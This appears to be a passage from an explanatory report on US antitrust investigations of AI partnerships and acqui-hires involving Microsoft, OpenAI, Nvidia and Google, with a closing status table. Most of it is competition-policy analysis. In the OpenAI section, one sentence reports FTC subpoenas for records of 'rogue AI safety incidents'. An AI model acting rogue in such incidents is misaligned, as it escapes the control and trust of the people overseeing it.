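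Ferguson shared some of Khan's concern about concentration. He warned against rushing to regulate AI, but he also wrote that it might be the biggest challenge yet to the large technology companies' dominance, and that the FTC had to stop those companies from blunting that challenge by controlling AI developers. In *Concurring and Dissenting Statement of Commissioner Melissa Holyoak* (2025), the other Republican commissioner agreed with him about the report's section on harms. But she thought the report left "no doubt" that Google, Amazon and Microsoft played significant roles in shaping AI markets, and she suggested that the FTC might later examine whether such deals restricted free speech.

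Ferguson was right that the section was speculative, but the staff had labelled it as a list of things to watch, which is useful to an agency deciding what to investigate. The Lexington Institute's *FTC Investigates AI Collusion*, a think-tank opinion piece, went further than Ferguson and said the FTC had "found nothing". That treats the study as a failed prosecution. The staff had not set out to prove a violation, so the fact that they didn't find one tells us little about whether the deals were lawful.

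### Did the partnerships create new rivals?

Defenders of the deals can argue that they increased competition, because few investors can supply the money needed to train a leading model, and fewer can supply the computers. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, said in April 2024 that models then in training cost close to $1 billion each and that the figure could reach $5 billion or $10 billion in 2025 and 2026. Without backing from Microsoft, Amazon and Google, OpenAI and Anthropic might have been much smaller, and Google might have faced weaker competition.

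Meyers (2024) argues in *Big tech rivalry could be the key to competition in AI* that competition authorities may have to accept that large technology companies will play a key role in AI, and should concentrate on making them compete fiercely with each other. Anthropic, for example, has two backers that compete in cloud computing, so it presumably has more bargaining power than a developer with only one.

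Others think the dependence is itself a reason to investigate. Bruegel (2024), a Brussels think tank, reports that authorities suspect large companies of using these agreements to stifle competition and make start-ups more dependent on them. Wheeler (2024), in *AI we need both competition and safety*, thinks the US investigations are warranted because AI relies on cloud and chip markets that are already concentrated. The 2025 article *Antitrust & AI supply chains* argues for acting early because it is much easier to keep a market open to new competitors than to reopen it after a few companies have won.

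By late 2026, OpenAI, Anthropic and Google were the leading developers of AI models. The success of OpenAI and Anthropic counts against the fear that cloud companies would hold back the developers they invested in. It is weaker evidence against Khan's argument about inputs, because if cloud companies favour their partners, those partners should do well and the harm would fall on developers without such a backer. In 2024, three independent start-ups, Inflection, Adept and Character.ai, lost their chief executives to Microsoft, Amazon and Google respectively, in deals that the FTC's staff discussed only briefly. A lack of computing power could explain these departures, but weak products or very generous offers could explain them just as easily.

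The partnerships may also have prevented some competition. Executives at one cloud company agreed that it made no sense to "double-spend" on generative AI when they had already invested in a partner. If they acted on this, the investment strengthened the partner and weakened the cloud company as a potential competitor. Another cloud company instead saw its partnership as a "bridge" until its own model was competitive, so the documents don't show a single effect even among three deals.

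An antitrust agency could object to an exclusivity clause, or to an investor's access to its partner's customer data, without blocking these investments altogether. But the investor may have offered the money partly to get such terms. The FTC's staff could not tell whether the developers could have raised the capital and obtained the computing power without those terms.

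## How were the Microsoft, OpenAI and Nvidia probes divided, and what came of them?

In June 2024, the Justice Department took the lead in investigating Nvidia, the dominant maker of AI chips, and the FTC took the lead in investigating Microsoft and OpenAI. By early December 2026, these investigations had not led either agency to bring an antitrust case against any of the three. The investigations of Microsoft and Nvidia were still open when journalists last reported on them. Officials had also begun to look at acqui-hires, deals in which a company hires a startup's staff, and often licenses its technology, instead of buying the startup.

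### Why the agencies had to negotiate

Before either agency opens an antitrust investigation, its staff ask the other agency for clearance. If both want the matter, the dispute goes to senior officials, and neither agency normally sends compulsory demands until they settle it. A disagreement can therefore delay an investigation that both agencies think is worthwhile.

The Justice Department and the FTC each had a reasonable claim to investigate Microsoft's investment in OpenAI. The Justice Department had brought the monopoly case against Microsoft in the 1990s and had traditionally led investigations of the company. The FTC had more recent experience because it had tried and failed to stop Microsoft from buying Activision Blizzard, and it was already studying the OpenAI partnership in its 6(b) inquiry. That study did not stop the Justice Department from opening its own investigation of the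 deal, as PYMNTS noted in a summary of Bloomberg's reporting on the dispute. According to ABA Journal's *Regulators set the stage for AI antitrust battles*, the stalemate had limited the government's ability to respond to changes in the industry.

### The June 2024 agreement

*The New York Times* first reported that the agencies had agreed on how to divide the probes. Jody Godoy wrote the Reuters story, about five months after Bartz's departure notice appeared. Godoy cited one unnamed person, who said the agencies had reached the deal over the previous week and would complete it within days. The Associated Press cited two unnamed people in *US antitrust enforcers will investigate leading AI companies Microsoft, Nvidia and OpenAI*, which ABC News carried. Axios also relied on a single source for *U.S. to open broad antitrust probe into AI giants*, and the Justice Department and the FTC declined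 to comment to Axios. These outlets may have talked to the same people, so their reports provide less confirmation than the number of stories suggests.

The agreement settled which agency could investigate which company. It was not an accusation, and either agency could still have looked at the evidence and done nothing. Godoy reflected this by writing that the deal "clears the way for potential antitrust investigations". The Associated Press wrote, a little more strongly, that officials had "decided to investigate".

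Godoy compared the deal with the agencies' 2019 agreement on the big technology companies, which led to lawsuits over several years. The Justice Department sued Google in October 2020, and the FTC sued Meta that December. The FTC sued Amazon in September 2023, and the Justice Department sued Apple in March 2024, almost five years after the agreement. Two and a half years without a case is therefore not unusual, though four companies are too few to support a forecast.

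### Microsoft

The FTC's main investigation of Microsoft covers much more than AI. In November 2024, Bloomberg reported that Khan had approved a demand for information hundreds of pages long, in a story Fortune republished as *Microsoft faces broad antitrust investigation from U.S. FTC* (2024). FTC lawyers had already spent more than a year informally interviewing Microsoft's competitors and business partners, so they must have started before the June agreement, which presumably let them move on to compulsory demands.

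Bloomberg's reporters later saw a copy of the demand. *Trump's FTC moves ahead with broad Microsoft antitrust probe* (Nylen, Sisco and Bass, 2025) reports that most of the questions concerned software licences, but about a third were about AI. The FTC wanted records going back to 2016 on what Microsoft spent to train models and obtain data. It also wanted to know whether profits from Microsoft's other businesses gave it an edge over other AI companies. At the Google trial, Nadella had made much the same complaint about Google's search profits.

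The FTC was also concerned that Microsoft had cut its own AI projects after investing in OpenAI. If Microsoft would otherwise have built competitive models, the partnership may have left customers with one strong developer instead of two. But Nylen and colleagues also report that Microsoft had scattered its AI work across several divisions and that Nadella was unhappy with the results. Microsoft might not have become a strong competitor on its own, and the FTC would have to show what the company could have achieved without OpenAI.

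In early 2026, the FTC sent civil investigative demands to at least six of Microsoft's competitors, according to unnamed sources in Bloomberg's *FTC Ratchets Up Microsoft Probe, Queries Rivals on Cloud, AI* (2026). The agency was looking for evidence that Microsoft makes it harder to use Windows and Office on other companies' cloud services. Customers have complained that licensing changes in 2019 made this much more expensive. The FTC also asked about Microsoft's bundling of AI and security software with Windows and Office.

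Bundling could matter a good deal for AI. If Microsoft includes its Copilot assistant in the price of Office, a company that already pays for Office would have to pay extra for a competing assistant, so being slightly better than Copilot may not be enough to win the sale. The government made a similar argument in the 1990s about Windows and Microsoft's web browser. Bundling can also save customers money and trouble, so the FTC would need evidence that it shuts competitors out and doesn't just make it harder for them to compete.

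Microsoft says it has loosened some of its licensing terms, and that some products work less well on other clouds because the underlying technology differs. Spokesman Alex Haurek told The Verge that the company's practices "promote competition" and pointed to the 63% annual growth of Google's cloud business. That growth counts against a claim that Microsoft has locked up the market, though Google might have grown faster under different licensing terms.

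According to an industry source cited in The Verge's *Microsoft could be the next Big Tech antitrust target* (Feiner, 2026), the demands generally had more than 15 questions, many with long sub-parts, about prices, bundling and the cost of entering Microsoft's markets. William Kovacic, the former FTC chair, told Feiner that agencies tend to gather this kind of information in the earlier stages of an investigation. The questions seem to have moved away from the OpenAI partnership, but that may only be because they went to competitors, who can describe Microsoft's licences but know little about its private dealings with OpenAI.

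The FTC has not publicly discussed the investigation in any of these stories, but Microsoft has effectively confirmed it. Haurek told Bloomberg in March 2025 that the company was "working cooperatively with the agency", and later told The Verge that it was "cooperating fully".

### OpenAI

There is much less evidence of a separate antitrust investigation of OpenAI. Reporting since June 2024 mostly concerns the company's relationship with Microsoft. According to Nylen and colleagues, the FTC had been investigating whether the two companies set up their deal as a partnership to avoid a merger review.

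Godoy wrote that Microsoft's investment in OpenAI would amount to a 49% stake in the nonprofit's for-profit subsidiary, but it was mainly a right to a share of profits, up to a limit. In October 2025, OpenAI completed a restructuring that turned the subsidiary into a more conventional company with ordinary shares. Microsoft then held about 27%, though later share sales may have reduced its stake.

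The smaller stake makes it harder to argue that Microsoft controls OpenAI. But Microsoft now holds shares with no ceiling on their value, so it may have as much reason as before to favour OpenAI over other developers. The restructuring also doesn't settle whether the original deal harmed competition. The Clayton Act can apply to buying a minority stake, and an agency can challenge a deal years after it closes.

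The FTC has taken some interest in OpenAI's restructuring. In January 2025, Ferguson backed a filing that supported Elon Musk's lawsuit against the plans, according to Nylen and colleagues. The filing was not an FTC accusation that OpenAI had broken antitrust law.

Two other FTC investigations of OpenAI are easy to confuse with this one, but neither shows what the FTC thinks of the Microsoft partnership. The 2023 investigation concerned consumer protection. In September 2026, Capelouto and Gold (2026) reported in *FTC probes OpenAI, Anthropic, and METR* on an inquiry that also covered METR, a group that evaluates AI models. The FTC then subpoenaed OpenAI and Anthropic for records of AI safety incidents, according to Stanciuc (2026) in *FTC subpoenas OpenAI and Anthropic over rogue AI safety incidents*. OpenAI said it would "engage constructively".

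### Nvidia

When the agencies divided the work, Nvidia had roughly 80% of the AI chip market, even counting the chips that Google, Microsoft and Amazon design for themselves. Its gross margin, the share of revenue left after the direct cost of its products, was between 70% and 80%. Godoy cited both figures as signs of its dominance. The Justice Department would also need evidence that Nvidia had shut out competitors.

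By August 2024, the department was reviewing Nvidia's sales practices and recent acquisitions, according to reports by The Information and *The New York Times* summarised in *Nvidia braces for antitrust probes* (Mendoza, 2024). Officials worried about Nvidia's power to decide who got its chips when demand far exceeded supply. The next month, *Nvidia slapped with subpoena as legal challenges mount* (King and Nylen, 2024) reported a more specific concern that Nvidia was penalising customers who also bought from other chipmakers. Two people told Reuters that investigators had asked about hardware bundling, according to the New Straits Times (2024).

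A penalty of this kind would work best during a shortage. A cloud company might want to buy a tenth of its chips from AMD, but if doing so could lose it its place in the queue for Nvidia's chips, the AMD chips would have to be good enough to make up for the delay. AMD could then lose the sale even with a better product at a lower price. But a seller with too few chips can't fill every order, and an angry customer may mistake ordinary rationing for punishment. Mendoza also cites a columnist's view that Nvidia's pricing power came from scarcity and that the market was too young to call a monopoly. The department would need contracts, messages or a pattern of deliveries to distinguish punishment from rationing.

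King and Nylen's sources said the department had sent subpoenas to Nvidia and other companies. Nvidia did not deny that there was an investigation, but a spokesperson told Fortune (2024) that the company had checked with the department and had received no subpoena, and added that Nvidia "wins on merit". Both accounts could be accurate if the department had sent a civil investigative demand, which journalists often call a subpoena, or if Nvidia's subpoena had not yet arrived.

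The investigation was still going on more than two years later, in October 2026, when *Nvidia under probe by US justice officials over Hugging Face acquisition* (Hess, 2026) described it as "years-long" and reported a second review alongside it. Nvidia had agreed in September to pay almost $13 billion for Hugging Face, a platform where developers share and test open AI models. The department was asking how the purchase would affect Nvidia's competitors, according to a Reuters report that Tom's Hardware summarised in *Dept of Justice reportedly probes Nvidia over $13 billion Hugging Face*.

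Hugging Face is useful to other chipmakers because developers can find models there whatever hardware they use. Nvidia might make models on the platform run best on its own chips, or put less work into supporting other companies' chips. Either step would also hurt Nvidia, since part of the platform's value comes from being open to all. The deal is an ordinary acquisition, so the department can sue to block it before the companies merge.

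Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, resigned in November 2026. *Nvidia dreigt met onderzoeken van Amerikaanse justitie* (Nieuws.nl, 2026) reports that two government officials told the news site Semafor that Nvidia could face several Justice Department investigations. *美国司法部对英伟达启动多项调查* (杨, 2026), a Chinese summary of the same report, says that only one of these, an antitrust investigation, was aimed directly at Nvidia. The others involved two technology companies, Megaspeed and Supermicro. Nvidia and the department did not comment.

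On 2 December, sources told ABC News that the Justice Department had subpoenaed Nvidia in an investigation of possible chip smuggling (*Nvidia subpoenaed by Justice Department in alleged AI chip smuggling probe*, 2026). This report does not show that the antitrust investigation has advanced.

### Deals built around hiring

The FTC was already examining one acqui-hire when the agencies divided the work in June 2024. That March, Microsoft had agreed to a $650 million deal with the startup Inflection AI. The deal let Microsoft use Inflection's models, and Microsoft hired most of the startup's staff, including its chief executive, Mustafa Suleyman. *The Wall Street Journal* first reported that the FTC was asking whether Microsoft had designed the deal to avoid a merger review. Companies then had to report mergers worth more than about $119 million, so buying Inflection outright for $650 million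 would normally have required notice. Microsoft said it was confident it had complied with the reporting rules. Neither the FTC nor Microsoft appears to have announced an outcome.

The reporting rules cover purchases of shares and assets. Hiring a startup's employees doesn't count as either, and neither, generally, does taking a non-exclusive licence, which leaves the startup free to license its technology to others. A company can therefore get most of what it wants from a startup without notifying anyone. But under the rules, the agencies must also disregard any device companies use to avoid notification. Investigators are therefore interested in how the companies chose the structure, and an email proposing a licence "so we don't have to file" would be far more damaging than the licence itself.

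An agency can also argue that a deal harmed competition, whether or not the companies had to give notice of it. Sisco (2025) makes this point in *Google faces antitrust investigation over deal for AI-fueled chatbots*, which covers the Justice Department's investigation of Google and Character.AI. In 2024, Character.AI's founders and some of its researchers joined Google, which also took a non-exclusive licence to the company's technology. Investors were to sell their shares at a price that valued the startup at $2.5 billion. Unnamed sources told Sisco that the department was examining whether Google had structured the agreement to avoid review. Google replied that it had "no ownership stake" in Character.AI, which remained a separate company. The investigation was at an early stage in May 2025, and the department had not accused Google of wrongdoing.

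Nvidia used a similar structure in December 2025, when it licensed technology from the chip designer Groq and hired its founder, Jonathan Ross, and several other executives. Kitson (2026), in *US investigates Nvidia deal with Groq over possible antitrust violation*, puts the deal at $17 billion. The Justice Department began looking into the deal soon afterwards and later sent Nvidia a formal request for information, according to a *New York Times* report summarised by Stanciuc (2026) in *The Justice Department is investigating whether Nvidia structured its Groq deal*. The department could seek fines but is unlikely to try to undo the deal.

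Nvidia called Groq's story "a prime example of the American system working as designed". It has a point, since investors are more willing to fund a risky chip company if they expect someone to pay well for its work, and engineers should be free to change jobs. But as Stanciuc argues, Groq can still exist and own its technology without being able to compete as it did before. The government seems to have a stronger case against the Groq deal than against Character.AI's, because Groq designed chips that competed with Nvidia's, and Nvidia already dominated the market.

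### Enforcement under Trump

The Trump administration kept most of these investigations going. Ferguson said in his first public remarks as FTC chair that investigating the technology sector was his highest priority. Bloomberg reported in February 2026 that he had largely continued Khan's work on the sector and added White House priorities such as alleged bias against conservatives. Under Ferguson, the FTC lost its case against Meta and is appealing the loss. It is still pursuing Amazon.

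Gail Slater succeeded Kanter as head of the Justice Department's Antitrust Division. In a speech at Fordham University in September 2025, she said the department would watch for conduct that blocked access to the resources AI companies need, according to PYMNTS's *US DOJ Signals Scrutiny of Antitrust Risks in AI Sector* (2025). Her position resembled Khan's argument about raw materials, but Slater presented open markets as a way to strengthen American dominance in AI. She was especially concerned about mergers intended to obtain data or keep it from competitors. She also said open-source models could help competition, provided no single company controlled them. Nvidia's bid for Hugging Face a year later raises a related concern, but Slater had already left the department in February 2026.

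Ferguson has made the clearest official statement on acqui-hires. Bloomberg's *US Is Scrutinizing Big Tech Talent Acquisitions, FTC Chief Says* (2026) quotes him as saying in January 2026, "We are beginning to examine these acqui-hires." The aim was to make sure they were not an attempt to get around merger review. "Beginning" is slightly odd, since the FTC had reportedly been looking at Inflection since 2024, but he may have meant a broader review of the practice.

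Official statements that spring were more general. The FTC's *Testimony of the Federal Trade Commission* (2026), delivered to a Senate committee on 15 April, promised "vigorous enforcement" and described the agency as often the "tip of the spear" for the administration's priorities. Law360's *FTC Focus* (2026), a column by lawyers at Proskauer, quoted the FTC as saying it was "very carefully monitoring" inputs to AI such as chips, data and specialist staff, though monitoring falls far short of a lawsuit. The lawyers expected more scrutiny of exclusive data deals, but law firms have some interest in telling clients that scrutiny is increasing.

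It has also become easier for the FTC to close an investigation quietly. When Feiner wrote about the Microsoft probe, the FTC had only two commissioners, both Republicans, so no Democratic commissioner could object to dropping the probe or make that decision public.

Democrats won both houses of Congress in November 2026, but this does not give them control of either agency. From January 2027 they will be able to hold hearings, issue subpoenas and press officials to explain their decisions. On 12 November, senior Democrats on two congressional committees opened an inquiry into the administration's dealings with Nvidia, according to Law360's *Top Dems Launch Probe Into Trump Admin's Nvidia Dealings*. The inquiry, their first move on Nvidia, was not about antitrust, but it could still bring out information about how the administration has treated the company. Any decision to sue remains with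 the Justice Department.

### Where each probe stands

| Probe | Agency | What unnamed sources reported | What officials or the company confirmed | Result by early December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Microsoft: cloud, software and AI | FTC | Long demand to Microsoft in 2024; demands to at least six competitors in early 2026 | Microsoft says it is cooperating | No case |
| Microsoft and Inflection | FTC | Inquiry into whether the deal avoided merger review | Microsoft says it followed the reporting rules | No announced outcome |
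| OpenAI and its Microsoft partnership | FTC | Inquiry into whether the deal avoided merger review, and into Microsoft's cuts to its own AI work | The FTC confirmed its separate 6(b) study | No case |
| Nvidia: sales practices | Justice Department | Questions about bundling and penalties for buying elsewhere | Nvidia denied in 2024 that it had received a subpoena | Still open in autumn 2026; no case |
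| Nvidia and Groq | Justice Department | Formal request for information | Nvidia defended the deal | No case |
| Nvidia and Hugging Face | Justice Department | Questions about the effect on competitors | No official confirmation in these reports | Under review in October 2026 |
| Google and Character.AI | Justice Department | Inquiry into whether the deal avoided merger review | Google said it was happy to answer regulators' questions | No announced outcome |
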